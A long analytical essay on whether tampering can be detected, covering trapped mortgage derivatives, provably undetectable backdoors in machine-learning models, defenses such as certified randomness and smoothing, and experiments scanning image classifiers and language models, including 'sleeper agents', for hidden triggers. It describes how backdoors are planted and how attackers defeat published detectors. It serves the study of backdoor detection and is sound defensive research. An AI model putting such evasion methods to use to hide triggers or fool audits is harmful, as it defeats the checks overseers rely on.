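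A contract could also punish traps by fining the seller heavily if anyone ever found a denser subgraph in his portfolio than random pooling would produce, even after the loans had defaulted or been paid off. Arora and colleagues think both remedies are imperfect because real sellers do not pool purely at random. They must also meet requirements such as a limit on loans from any one state, and may create a dense subgraph without knowing it. A buyer who found it, by luck or with a lot of computing, could then collect the fine from an honest seller.

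Setting the fine equal to the price of the derivative does not solve this. A buyer who found a dense subgraph could keep quiet, collect the payments if the derivative did well, and demand his money back if it failed. The fine also works only if somebody eventually finds the subgraph, and a bank whose lemon classes only partly default may be able to hide it.

Zuckerman's own solution uses no random numbers. A regulator would prescribe one fixed graph for the whole portfolio, or a seller would adopt it to attract buyers. The seller could still put his loan classes anywhere in the graph, but its shape would stop him from concentrating the lemons. Suppose there are 10 lemon classes and each supplies loans to 100 derivatives, for 1,000 lines in all. In a good enough expander graph, at least 900 derivatives contain exactly one lemon, whichever 10 classes are bad. Zuckerman proves that moving the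 lemons around then changes the total value of any tranche by at most a tenth of the lemons' total cost.

An honest seller could not prove that an arbitrary graph was free of traps, but mathematicians can build particular graphs with such a proof. Zuckerman's argument also allows for loans that tend to default together in a bad economy, which the simple model in the 2012 paper leaves out.

However, his method works only if the derivatives outnumber the lines from lemon classes, so the average derivative must hold less than one lemon. The portfolio in the earlier example has 2,500 derivatives and up to 20,000 such lines. The expanders we know how to build are also much weaker than random graphs. With 200 lemon classes, Zuckerman's theorem improves on the obvious limit, the total cost of the lemons, only for portfolios of trillions of derivatives. The theorem also covers only the damage from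 where the seller puts the lemons. If every loan were a lemon, the seller could gain nothing by moving them, and the portfolio would pass.

### Payoffs that are harder to shift

A trap needs only about √D lemons to make an ordinary CDO with D loans fail. In 2012 Arora and colleagues wrote that other payoff rules would force the seller to use so many lemons that known tests could find them. They promised to describe these rules in a future paper but seem never to have published it. They had considered two candidate rules.

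One such derivative pays if the number of defaults is odd. If good loans default 10 percent of the time, 50 good loans in a pool of 400 keep the chance of payment within a thousandth of a percentage point of one half, whatever happens to the other 350. To change the odds, the seller would have to fill almost the whole pool with lemons. But the derivative pays only about half the time however good the loans are, and a single extra default can make it pay when it otherwise would not. Anyone who controlled the last loan to be settled could also decide whether it pays.

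The other candidate is a tree of majorities. It divides the loans into groups of three and counts each group as defaulted if at least two of its loans default. It repeats this with the groups until one result is left. An extra default can never help the buyer, which makes the rule more natural. With D = 3ᵏ loans, the seller needs 2ᵏ lemons, or about D^0.63, in the right places to force a failure.

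That is more than √D, but the advantage appears only in large pools. With 729 loans, 64 lemons force the tree to fail, while a derivative that pays if fewer than half the loans default needs nearly 80 to fail 99.9 percent of the time. The tree starts to need more lemons than that derivative at 6,561 loans, and at 1.6 million it needs only about twice as many. The tree is reasonable for a theorem about growing portfolios, but it would do little to protect pools of a few hundred mortgages.

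### Certifying the random numbers

A bank could ask Snoogle for a cryptographic proof that it trained the classifier as agreed, although producing one takes much more computing than the training. The proof would not rule out the white-box backdoors unless it also covered the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank supply these numbers, that Snoogle prove it sampled them correctly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

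The joint method builds on a coin-flipping protocol that Manuel Blum described in 1981. In a two-party version, Snoogle picks a random string of bits and sends the bank a commitment, which hides the string but stops Snoogle from changing it later. The bank replies with its own random string. Snoogle then reveals its string, and they combine the two by recording a 1 wherever the strings differ and a 0 wherever they agree. The result is random as long as either party chose honestly. Snoogle learns the result first and could refuse to reveal its string if it disliked the result, so the bank has to treat a refusal as cheating.

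In the networks with a frozen first layer, the bank could regenerate that layer from the combined string and check that it matches. This would also stop the trainer who plants colliding inputs, because he would not have chosen the weights and would have to search for a pattern like any outsider. The bank would still need a proof for the layers that Snoogle trained.

### Unexplained constants in a public standard

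Cryptographers have already faced a case in which nobody could tell whether someone had chosen supposedly random numbers for a purpose. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST recommended four methods for generating random-looking bits, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Computers can easily multiply such a point by a whole number, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover the number from the result. In each round the generator multiplied both points by a secret number s. It output most of the digits of s × Q and used s × P to make the secret for the next round. The standard listed P and Q without explaining where they came from.

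In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that an eavesdropper who knew a number d for which P = d × Q could predict everything the generator produced afterwards. Multiplying s × Q by d gives s × P, and so the next secret. The generator left out 16 bits of each output, so the eavesdropper would have to try about 65,000 possibilities. Shumow and Ferguson did not claim that anyone knew d. Such a number exists for every pair of points on the curve, so even unlimited computing could not show from P and Q alone whether the person who chose them knew it. Nor could it show from a network alone whether the person who made it knew of colliding inputs it contains.

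In September 2013 the New York Times reported that leaked memos appeared to confirm that the National Security Agency had engineered the weakness. NIST advised people to stop using the method and later removed it from the standard. In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper Networks found unauthorized code in its firewalls, and researchers discovered that an intruder had replaced the company's own value of Q with another, though neither value looked wrong.

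NIST could have avoided the suspicion by using a hash function to derive the points from a published seed, and the standard described how users could do this themselves. Similarly, a client who sees a trainer's random numbers also needs evidence that the trainer could not have chosen them.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

A bank that has no say in training can still change how it uses the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze randomized smoothing, in which the bank makes many copies of each application, adds random noise to each copy and averages the classifier's answers. They prove that this neutralizes a backdoor if the bank knows a limit on how much a trigger can change an application and adds noise on a somewhat larger scale.

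The method works because adding noise makes an application and its triggered version hard to tell apart. Suppose the bank adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every entry, and the trigger changes the input by a total length γ. The statistical distance between the two sets of noisy copies is about 0.4γ/σ when γ is small compared with σ. If σ is ten times γ, the trigger can change the share of copies that the classifier approves by at most 4 percentage points, so it can change the decision only for applications that were already close to the borderline.

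The noise also hides real differences between applicants, which lowers accuracy. In the earlier Fourier-feature example, with a key of length 20 and an input of a million entries, the bank would need to add noise with a standard deviation of 200 to every entry to get the same 4-point limit. That would make the classifier useless if typical entries were around 1. A trainer who knows how much noise the bank will add can also plan a larger trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) note in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that the theorem applies only to models that are already fairly smooth.

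*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a more basic problem. Smoothing makes the answers to similar inputs agree without making them correct. A trainer could plant wrong answers for a favored person's application and for every input near it. Most of the noisy copies would then get the wrong answer too, and the region could be so small that the classifier's overall accuracy barely changed.

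### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Their own method avoids running the model on the suspicious input or anything near it. It uses an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds numbers modulo n (keeping only the remainder after division by n) gives wrong answers to a random 15 percent of requests. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, so that u cancels out. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time. If the user repeats this 501 times with a new u each time, the most common answer is wrong less than once in a million.

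The same method works on a classifier or a scoring model if the correct answers have enough structure. If the correct score for an application x is a weighted sum of its entries, it is also the sum of the correct scores for any two inputs that add up to x. The bank can ask the model to score two such inputs instead of x and add the results, repeat this with many random pairs, and combine the sums in a way that ignores outliers. The hard part of the proof is choosing the pairs so that each input, on its own, looks like an ordinary application. The model must be accurate on ordinary applications, or the bank's tests would expose it, so most of the scores will be right even if x contains a trigger. Computer scientist Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, compared this kind of defense to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

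Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that the approach works for three kinds of correct answer:

- Linear functions, as in the example above. The bank cleans one answer at a time.
- Polynomials, which can also multiply entries together. Here too, the bank cleans one answer at a time.
- "Fourier-heavy" functions of yes-or-no inputs, which depend mostly on whether the number of yeses in a few particular groups of inputs is odd or even. A rule that uses only five facts about an applicant qualifies, and so does a shallow decision tree. In this case the bank can produce an entire clean model.

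The correct answers only have to be close to one of these forms, and the bank can check any assumption the proofs make about the supplied model. For Fourier-heavy functions, the cleaned model is statistically almost the same whether or not the original had a backdoor, so the key becomes useless. For linear functions and polynomials, the proofs guarantee that no prediction changes by more than a small amount.

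The method also has to take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the bank would have no reason to buy one. It requires assumptions about the correct answers because, as the paper shows, no such method works for every kind of data. It therefore suits simple scoring rules, but nobody has a comparable description of which photographs show a cat or which reply to a prompt is right. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary.

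### Checking one input at a time

A defender could also leave the model alone and try to recognize triggers as they arrive. This avoids the 2022 impossibility results, which concern a tester who sees the model but no triggered input. Christiano and colleagues, then at the Alignment Research Center, study this defense as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest yes-or-no function f from an agreed class.
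2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input, or f* with x*. The defender can read the whole function and see its answers to random inputs, and must decide whether to accept or reject.

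The attacker has to choose f before seeing the trigger x*, because otherwise the defender could not tell whether a backdoor had been inserted or removed. Suppose every function in the class answers "yes" to exactly one input. An attacker who already knew x* could pick an f that answers "yes" only to x*, and an f* that answers "yes" only to some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would receive a function with one random "yes" and an input to which it answers "no".

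With unlimited computing, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of answers. If the attacker's inputs all come from such a set, changing a function's answer on one of them gives another function that is just as plausible as the original. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can be almost sure of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

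The defender learns the function from a sample of its answers, predicts what the answer to the suspicious input should be, and repeats this with new samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, he rejects the input. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. With 100,000 examples per sample, the best general prediction method is wrong at most 0.1 percent of the time on average, and at most 10 percent of samples contain an altered answer. Because the defender uses a majority vote, the altered answers have almost no effect, and he loses well under 1 percent of the time.

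Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a defender with limited computing power, any class of functions that is efficiently learnable from random examples is also efficiently defendable, but the reverse does not hold. For decision trees of polynomial size with uniformly random inputs, they give a defense that takes no longer than running the tree once, which is faster than learning it.

Christiano and colleagues show that the class of all polynomial-size logic circuits has no efficient defense if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, and scrambles the program that computes it. To add a backdoor, he changes the function's output on the input x*. The defender cannot predict what that output should have been, and the scrambling hides that the program treats x* differently.

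Large neural networks can imitate any such circuit, so no efficient defense protects all of them. But the attacker in this proof also chooses the honest function and can make it as obscure as he likes, so the theorem leaves open whether an efficient defense exists for networks produced by ordinary training. The positive results are also limited, because they do not cover an attacker who picks the trigger himself, such as a particular friend's application.

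### What the buyer must know or control

Each protection replaces the search for tampering with something else that the buyer has to know or be able to impose:

| Protection | The buyer must know | The buyer must control |
|---|---|---|
| Random pooling by a public authority | That the authority is honest | Where the seller gets his random numbers |
| Fine for a dense subgraph | How dense an honest portfolio can be | The terms of the contract |
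| Prescribed expander graph | That there are few lemons | Which derivatives draw on which classes |
| Tree of majorities | That the pools are large enough | The payoff rule |
| Certified training | Which training method is right for the task | The random numbers, at least in part |
| Smoothing | How far a trigger can move an input | The noise added to each input |
| Removal without detection | What form the correct answers take | Which inputs reach the model |
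| Runtime check | That the model comes from a simple enough class | Whether to act on each answer |

Buyers of derivatives could impose most of their protections through a regulator or by refusing to buy. A client who hires a trainer is often in a weaker position. Certified training suits a bank that only needs computing power and can specify the exact algorithm to run. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open the case where the bank hires Snoogle for its expertise, and such a bank is also unlikely to know what form the correct answers take. It would have to rely on empirical detectors, which are not proven to catch every backdoor.

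## Experiments on finding backdoors in trained models

Published backdoor detectors have mostly failed when researchers edited a finished network to plant a backdoor modelled on the proofs. Detectors have done much better when researchers planted the backdoor by training a network on doctored examples.

### Sparse secrets in image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* adapts the 2022 ReLU construction to pre-trained image classifiers. Choudhary and colleagues hide a faint pattern in the network's last layers and cover it with random noise. The network then usually gives the attacker's chosen label to an image with a matching set of small pixel changes. In their version of the guessing game, the honest model is the original network with only the noise added.

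They prove that if sparse PCA is hard, every efficient tester's advantage shrinks toward zero as the layers get wider. The rest of their evidence comes from experiments on a small convolutional network, the deeper ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using pictures of everyday objects, house numbers and traffic signs. For each of the nine combinations of network and picture type, they made ten pairs of backdoored and reference models. The trigger worked on at least 93 percent of the object pictures but on only 61 to 75 percent of the traffic signs.

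They then ran three detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for a label that images can be moved to with an unusually small change. FeatureRE searches the network's internal representations, and UNICORN combines the two approaches. Added up over the nine combinations, the results were:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged, out of 90 | Clean reference models flagged, out of 90 |
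|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

Choudhary and colleagues summarize these results as a mean advantage of 0.12. This figure averages the absolute gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate, so a detector that flags more clean models than backdoored ones still scores above zero. With only ten models on each side, chance would give Neural Cleanse a score of about 0.16, and it scored 0.14. FeatureRE flagged nearly every small convolutional network and none of the others, so its flags depended on the architecture. UNICORN did better, and chance would produce a lead as large as its 28 to 15 only about once in 40 trials. Because three detectors were tested, this is suggestive but not strong evidence.

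Checking accuracy, a much simpler test, would have beaten all three on some of these networks. On house numbers, the ResNet-18 reference models averaged 94.3 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while the backdoored ones averaged 85.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.2. If those scores roughly follow a bell curve, a bank that rejected every model below 93 percent would catch about nine in ten backdoored models and almost never reject a reference model. The test would work less well on the vision transformers, which lost less than 1.5 points on average.

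This does not contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as layers grow and gives no guarantee for a layer of a given width. But an undetectable backdoor has to leave accuracy unchanged, and several of these backdoors changed it. For those networks, the failure of three published detectors is better evidence that the detectors are weak than that the backdoor is undetectable.

### Whether a noisy copy is a fair comparison

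The choice of honest model is also disputed. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce a network with this noise added to its weights. Choudhary and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that the noisy copy behaves like the original, so a detector that rejects it rejects a harmless model. If so, no efficient detector can catch the backdoored models without also rejecting harmless ones about as often.

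The copy does not behave exactly like the original. The proof covers only the images that the original classifies by a clear margin, and the two networks agreed on between 97.2 and 99.97 percent of images, depending on the combination. A larger problem is that the argument applies only to detectors that must accept every harmless model. A public repository of models could reject any network whose weights contain unexplained noise. If honest trainers never add such noise, this rule would stop the backdoor without rejecting their models. It is unknown whether anyone could recognize the noise in practice, but the theorem does not rule it out, because both sources in its guessing game contain the noise.

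Choudhary and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by training the last layers further on a few hundred clean images. After 20 passes through those images, the trigger still worked more than 99 percent of the time on two of the three architectures trained on everyday objects. Its success rate fell from 80 to 3 percent on ResNet-18 with house numbers and from 75 to 5 percent on the convolutional network with traffic signs. Accuracy on ordinary images recovered much faster than the backdoor faded. One pass raised the accuracy of the ResNet-18 models for house numbers from 85.2 to 92.9 percent, so a client who watched only accuracy could wrongly conclude that the model was clean.

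### Channels that the network already contains

A classifier that tells deer from horses must have some internal direction along which the two differ. Eggen and colleagues strengthen such a direction, then compute a change to the image that pushes it along that direction. The 2022 construction added a random direction instead. They tested ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on everyday objects and three kinds of medical image, with two pairs of classes for each combination of model and image type. For one pair, the attack made melanomas be classified as dermatofibromas, which are benign.

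They do not prove that backdoors in these networks are undetectable. The 2022 proof requires a secret direction chosen at random, but a capable tester could estimate the direction used here from the network's representations. They conjecture that detection is still infeasible, because trained weights contain many strong directions that nobody planted.

On average, the triggers moved 93 percent of images to the target class in the backdoored networks, and the same altered images fooled the untampered networks 53 percent of the time. The backdoor raised the success rate from 0 to 89 percent for one pair of blood cell types, but only from 96 to 100 percent for one pair of tissue types. Eggen and colleagues computed these triggers for the backdoored networks, so triggers computed for the untampered networks might have fooled them more than 53 percent of the time. As with the lattice-based backdoor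 of 2022, the key gives less of an advantage than its success rate suggests.

Neural Cleanse found none of the 16 backdoors. Eggen and colleagues counted a backdoor as found if the detector named the right target class in at least five of ten runs. The failure is not surprising, because Neural Cleanse is designed for backdoors that send images of any class to one label, and these backdoors redirect only a single class. A second detector, SmoothInv, tries to rebuild the trigger from one image, but it produced triggers that worked for wrong classes as well as the right one.

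They also tried to disable the backdoor without losing more than 5 percent of accuracy. Depending on the pair, the triggers still worked on 44 to 100 percent of images after they removed little-used weights, 35 to 100 percent after they limited the largest weights, and 55 to 100 percent after they added noise to the weights. Eggen and colleagues conclude that no defence neutralized the attack without making the model unusable.

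Their figures contain two exceptions. For one pair of tissue types, limiting the largest weights cut the trigger's success rate from 88 to 35 percent, compared with 27 percent for the same images on the clean network, and accuracy dropped by 3 points. For one pair of blood cell types, the success rate fell from 90 to 54 percent, compared with 49 percent on the clean network, and accuracy dropped by 1 point. In both cases, the defence removed nearly all of the success rate that the backdoor had added.

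### Scanning language models for triggers

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed that safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models they called "sleeper agents". An overlapping team there then found that simple probes of such models' internal activity could detect when one was about to misbehave. These probes work only once the model has received a trigger, so researchers have since tried to find the trigger beforehand.

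Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that detects backdoors without being told the trigger or the bad behavior. Language models tend to memorize some of their training data, and the scanner uses this. When it feeds a model the special markers that separate turns in a conversation, the model often repeats fragments of its training examples, and it repeats poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner picks out phrases from these fragments and scores each on how the model reacts to it. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt and to make its output nearly deterministic. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording.

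According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always produced the same response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner was also tested on six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, so their output varied, and it rebuilt a working trigger for most but not all of them. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify its own model, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

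Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still correctly clear 13 clean models in a row about 5 percent of the time. This matters for large collections. In a repository of 100,000 models, 100 of them poisoned, a scanner with a hit rate of 88 percent and a false-alarm rate of only 1 percent would flag 88 poisoned models and about 1,000 clean ones.

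### Comparing a suspect with a public model

The scanner also depends on the model having memorized its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorization in a backdoored model they had trained themselves. Their own method relies on triggers being rare. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect handles normal requests but never sees the trigger. They then run both models on separate prompts and list the ones where the two differ most.

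They tried this on about a dozen suspect models, including eight with planted backdoors and others with different hidden behaviors, such as deliberately doing badly on tests or censoring political topics. They used 518 groups of ten prompts, and a language model rated how closely each group related to the suspect model's hidden behavior. A ranking with the most relevant groups at the top scores 1. For the eight backdoors, rankings from the measure that separated better scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random rankings scored between 0.17 and 0.31.

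These scores don't measure hit rates or false-alarm rates. The method always ranks some group at the top, even for a clean model, and a person must decide whether the top groups point to anything. The set must also contain prompts that resemble the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues generated most of the set by asking for a wide range of ordinary queries, but they specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain similar ones. That is plausible for a trigger such as strong enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but much less so for an arbitrary string of characters.

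In an auditing game, one team hides a behavior in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Haselhorst and colleagues, citing 2025 work on such audits by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describe finding hidden behaviors as feasible but labor-intensive. Outsiders have done poorly when they had to recover exact triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that in a public competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, optimization-based searches for triggers recovered about 16 percent of their targets, no better than guessing random sentences.

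### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar tries to find the trigger without running the suspect model. The auditor has the suspect's weights, the public model it was trained from, and at least five harmless models trained from the same starting point. For each of the roughly 50,000 word fragments the model can read, the method measures how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on it. A high score alone is weak evidence of a trigger, because any further training tends to amplify the same fragments. For example, the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore reports the fragment whose score stands out most from its scores in the harmless models.

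Khilar fixed the method in advance and then tested it on new backdoors in two small language models. The method's first choice was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 cases. For example, it returned "ledger" for the trigger "Quartz ledger:". In a separate test of false alarms, a version that corrects for differences in training flagged none of six clean models, while the uncorrected version flagged two. Khilar worked alone and built both the backdoors and the detector, so the test was less blind than one in which someone else hides the triggers. The models also had to learn only one artificial task, answering questions about capital cities.

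It is doubtful that this would work on larger models. Khilar cites a detector of poisoned add-on weights that ranked every poisoned model above every clean one at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, it ranked a random poisoned model above a random clean one only 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Khilar also quotes the conclusion of TrojAI, a program run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, that weight analysis works best on smaller models for which reference sets exist, and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

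### Attackers who know the detector

In all these tests, the results depend on whether the attacker was trying to evade that particular detector. Khilar's method still worked in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the layers the method reads unchanged, but it failed against two better-informed attackers. The first left more layers unchanged and disguised them, which defeated the method on all 16 models. When the disguise was random noise, every backdoor still worked perfectly. The second trained the model to keep Khilar's score low, which defeated the method on all eight models without weakening the backdoor or reducing ordinary accuracy.

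Haselhorst and colleagues had a better result against an informed attacker, who trained the suspect model to resemble the public model internally but could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. But they tried only one natural attack, and its failure is weak evidence that no better attack exists. Khilar's informed attackers reduced a perfect detection score to zero. An attacker who can compute a published detector's score can often train against it, so a hit rate measured on attackers who ignored the detector is closer to a best case than to a forecast. Defenders can keep some of their detectors secret, but a detector that no outsider has tested is harder to trust.

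### What the two kinds of experiment can show

The scanners' successes do not contradict the theorems, which concern a trainer who controls the weights or the random numbers. An attacker who only adds doctored examples has much less control, because the training process determines how the network stores the trigger, and nothing in ordinary training makes the network hide it. Kaneko's result that a defender with similar examples can learn any trigger rule an attacker can teach is one reason such backdoors should be easier to find. Khilar presents the 14 successes as an example of that claim, not as evidence against the impossibility results.

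A scanner's hit rate is still useful to a client who mainly fears doctored data, possibly including text that strangers have posted online. It is also relevant to behavior that no attacker planted, such as cheating on coding tests, which a model may have learned in training. But it doesn't measure how often the scanner would catch a backdoor planted by a trainer who had read the 2022 proofs.

The detectors' failures on edited networks do not prove undetectability either. Three detectors are a tiny fraction of all efficient tests, and the accuracy test shows how easily researchers can overlook a better one. Such an experiment would be more informative if it also ran the detectors on crude backdoors in the same networks. If the detectors caught those but missed the new ones, the way the new ones were hidden would explain the failure. Choudhary and colleagues compare only their own backdoored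 models with clean references, so FeatureRE might have failed on any backdoor in most of these networks. Even with that control, the case for undetectability would still rest on the proof and on the hardness of sparse PCA.

Such experiments are good for checking the conditions of a proof and refuting overly strong claims. One successful test is enough to show that the backdoor in a given network can be detected at the network's actual size, even if detection becomes infeasible as networks grow. Experiments can also measure what the theorems leave out, such as how much accuracy a network loses when it is backdoored, and how much more an attacker can do with the backdoor key than anyone could do to a clean network.

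### Why access changes the result

Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that a company offers only through an online service. The 2022 signature backdoor shows the importance of access even more clearly, because only someone who reads the weights could notice it. A detector's score therefore means little unless we also know what the detector had access to.

Training data helps find a backdoor when the attacker has poisoned it, because the poisoned examples contain the trigger. The scanner's first step in effect recovers some of that data from the model itself. Training data would be useless against the 2022 construction, in which the trainer tampers only with the random numbers.

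A clean reference model helps the most in finding a backdoor, if it is close enough to the suspect model. Khilar's method recovers nothing without harmless models to show which changes are normal. The backdoored networks of Eggen and colleagues differ from their clean originals only in the output layer, so a client with the original file would see the change immediately. A clean network that the client trained separately would be much less useful, because two honest training runs also produce different weights. Eggen and colleagues therefore limit their conjecture to clients who have no clean model and cannot train one.

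Choudhary and colleagues' theorem holds even if the tester knows the original weights, because the noise changes the reference model's weights too. But a client who had the original network would have no reason to use the altered copy.

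## How far real mortgage securities fit the proof

The theorems describe a bank that assigns independent loans to thousands of securities at random and in public view. Arora and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that real mortgage pools were put together differently. Sellers picked loans by hand to make a diversified portfolio and hoped the loans were "sufficiently independent".

When sellers hand-pick the loans in each pool, there is no agreed distribution of honest pools. A bank that buys most of its loans from one Californian lender will fill some pools with Californian loans without meaning any harm, and a buyer who noticed would have found a dense subgraph but no fraud. One reader of the CITP post similarly argued that ordinary unevenness makes deliberate loading hard to prove without internal memos. This gives a dishonest seller more cover for reasons unrelated to computational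 hardness.

The assumption that loans default independently matters more. A trap works because chance then moves the number of defaults in a pool of D loans by only about √D/2, so about √D lemons can outweigh it. In a pool of 10,000 loans, chance moves the count by about 50. If house prices push every default rate up or down together, typically by five percentage points, the count moves by about 500. If the bank still sets the limit three standard deviations above the average, 600 lemons, which would make failure nearly certain if defaults were independent, raise its chance only from 0.1 percent to about 0.5 percent.

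Arora and colleagues reply that holders can easily hedge the shared part of the risk, for instance with an industry price index. They also prove their results for a version of the Gaussian copula, the industry's standard model of joint defaults, in which loans are correlated within a class but independent between classes. But a hedge pays the holder separately and doesn't change the derivative, which still fails based on the raw number of defaults. The seller would therefore need a contract whose limit on defaults moved with the index.

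The model also gives every buyer a full list of which loans went into which pools. In practice, there was no public record of a firm's derivative trades. The paper rightly treats the list as a concession to buyers, since every test for a trap needs it. Without the list, a bank can hide a trap simply by not publishing its pools.

### How many deals a bank would need

Keith Irwin complained that nobody had worked out whether detection was infeasible at the sizes banks actually sold. The working paper's own list of constraints allows a rough answer. Suppose there are L lemon classes, and each of m trapped derivatives gets k√D extra lemons. The trap must contain more lines than there are lemon classes, because otherwise honest portfolios contain groups just as dense. It must also be small enough to escape the four-cycle and semidefinite tests. Together these give

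L / (k√D) < m < L√(M/N) / k²

The upper end of the range for m, the number of derivatives the bank traps, is √C/k times the lower end, where C is the number of loans in each class. In the worked example there are 10,000 classes of 100 loans and 2,500 derivatives of 400 loans, and k is 6. If L is the number of lemon classes, the range runs from L/120 to L/72. These ends differ only by a factor of 1.7, but the theory requires m to be far from both. With 200 lemon classes, the bank can trap two derivatives.

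Buyers would lose $340. Honest shuffling already costs them about $1,400. The earlier cost table uses units in which a good class is worth about 1 (here $50), so the $340 loss is 0.07n. The table gives 2n, but it leaves out constant factors, here k², or 36.

Even those two derivatives would not stay hidden, because they would share far more classes than untampered pairs do. Adding lemon classes makes the overlap less conspicuous but also makes untampered derivatives fail. With 1,000 lemon classes, the bank could trap at most 13 derivatives, while about 370 untampered ones would fail anyway. Using 80 lemons per trapped pool instead of 120 widens the range only to a factor of 2.5.

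Arora and colleagues write that their constants are reasonable and that most of the large-scale effects are "already significant at magnitude of thousands". That is fair for the bell-curve approximation, which works well with 400 loans, but not for hiding a trap, which needs 3,600 loans in each class to get a tenfold range with k = 6.

This also sets a minimum number of derivatives a bank must sell. Each derivative takes its D loans from D different classes, so D cannot exceed N, and C, which equals MD/N, cannot exceed M. A bank therefore needs more than 36 derivatives for the range to exist, and at least 3,600 for a tenfold range.

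Real CDO counts were smaller. Larry Cordell, Yilin Huang and Meredith Williams of the Philadelphia Fed counted 727 CDOs that all banks together issued from 1999 to 2007, backed by mortgage bonds and similar securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Goldman Sachs sold 47 synthetic CDOs, which track bonds without owning them, between July 2004 and May 2007. With 47, a buyer who had the full list could use a computer cluster to try all of the roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁴ possible sets of trapped CDOs, a large but feasible job. For each set, the best candidates for the lemons are the bonds that its CDOs share most often.

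Banks sold more of the simpler mortgage bonds, perhaps hundreds each for the largest banks, and the pools were bigger. New York Fed economists analyzed one pool, assembled by Goldman Sachs in 2006, that held 3,949 subprime loans. These bonds come closer to the model in scale, but the loans in such a pool came from one lender and often from a few states, so they could hardly belong to 3,949 independent classes.

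The parameters that Arora and colleagues choose for CDO-squared violate one of the proof's constraints. They set M = N^0.8, D = N^0.3, n = N^0.8, m = N^0.7 and k = 6, and state that these values satisfy all the constraints. The four-cycle constraint requires one side to grow faster than the other, but here both grow as N^0.4. Once the constants are included, the trap is 18 times too large at every N. A slightly smaller trap, such as m = N^0.68, repairs the theorem, but only for extremely large portfolios. C is only N^0.1 with these parameters, so a workable range exists only when there are more than about 4 × 10¹⁵ loan classes, far more than the number of loans in the world.

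The test instance on Healthy Algorithms has a different problem. It has 1,000 derivatives of 500 loans and 1,000 classes, with 25 derivatives tied more closely than chance to 25 hidden classes. The code draws a trapped derivative's 15 planted lines separately from its other 485 and merges duplicates, so trapped derivatives end up with about 493 classes and honest ones with exactly 500. Counting each derivative's lines is therefore enough to expose the trap. If the code were fixed, the trap would be much harder to find but would do almost no harm. By the earlier payoff rule, the trap raises each trapped derivative's chance of failure from about 0.7 to 1.6 percent, or one extra failure in every four or five portfolios.

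None of this affects the theorems, which concern what happens as portfolios grow. But it weakens Barak's reply to Irwin that real-world complications should only make pricing harder. A trap has to be both harmful and hidden, and at realistic sizes few or no traps can be both, though Barak may be right about pricing in general.

### Raters who never looked at the graph

Lipton (2009) raised similar doubts in *Helping Wall Street Cheat With Theory*. A problem that is hard in theory may be easy at the sizes used in practice, good approximations may exist, and the problem may be easier on graphs with a planted pattern than on others. Arora answered in the comments that the approximate versions are also believed to be hard, but agreed that for moderate sizes "there are probably ways to get around the intractability". He added that the rating methods in use would miss a trap even at those sizes,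 and that the market was so opaque that it was unclear how anyone would put the graph together.

Rating agencies used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random defaults for the loans in a pool from an assumed distribution, calculates what each tranche receives, and repeats this many times. If the simulation assumes the same default rate for lemon classes as for good ones, a trapped pool looks the same as an honest one. The method also doesn't compare one pool with another. A footnote in the 2009 draft therefore warns that raters may miss tampering even where the subgraph problem is easy.

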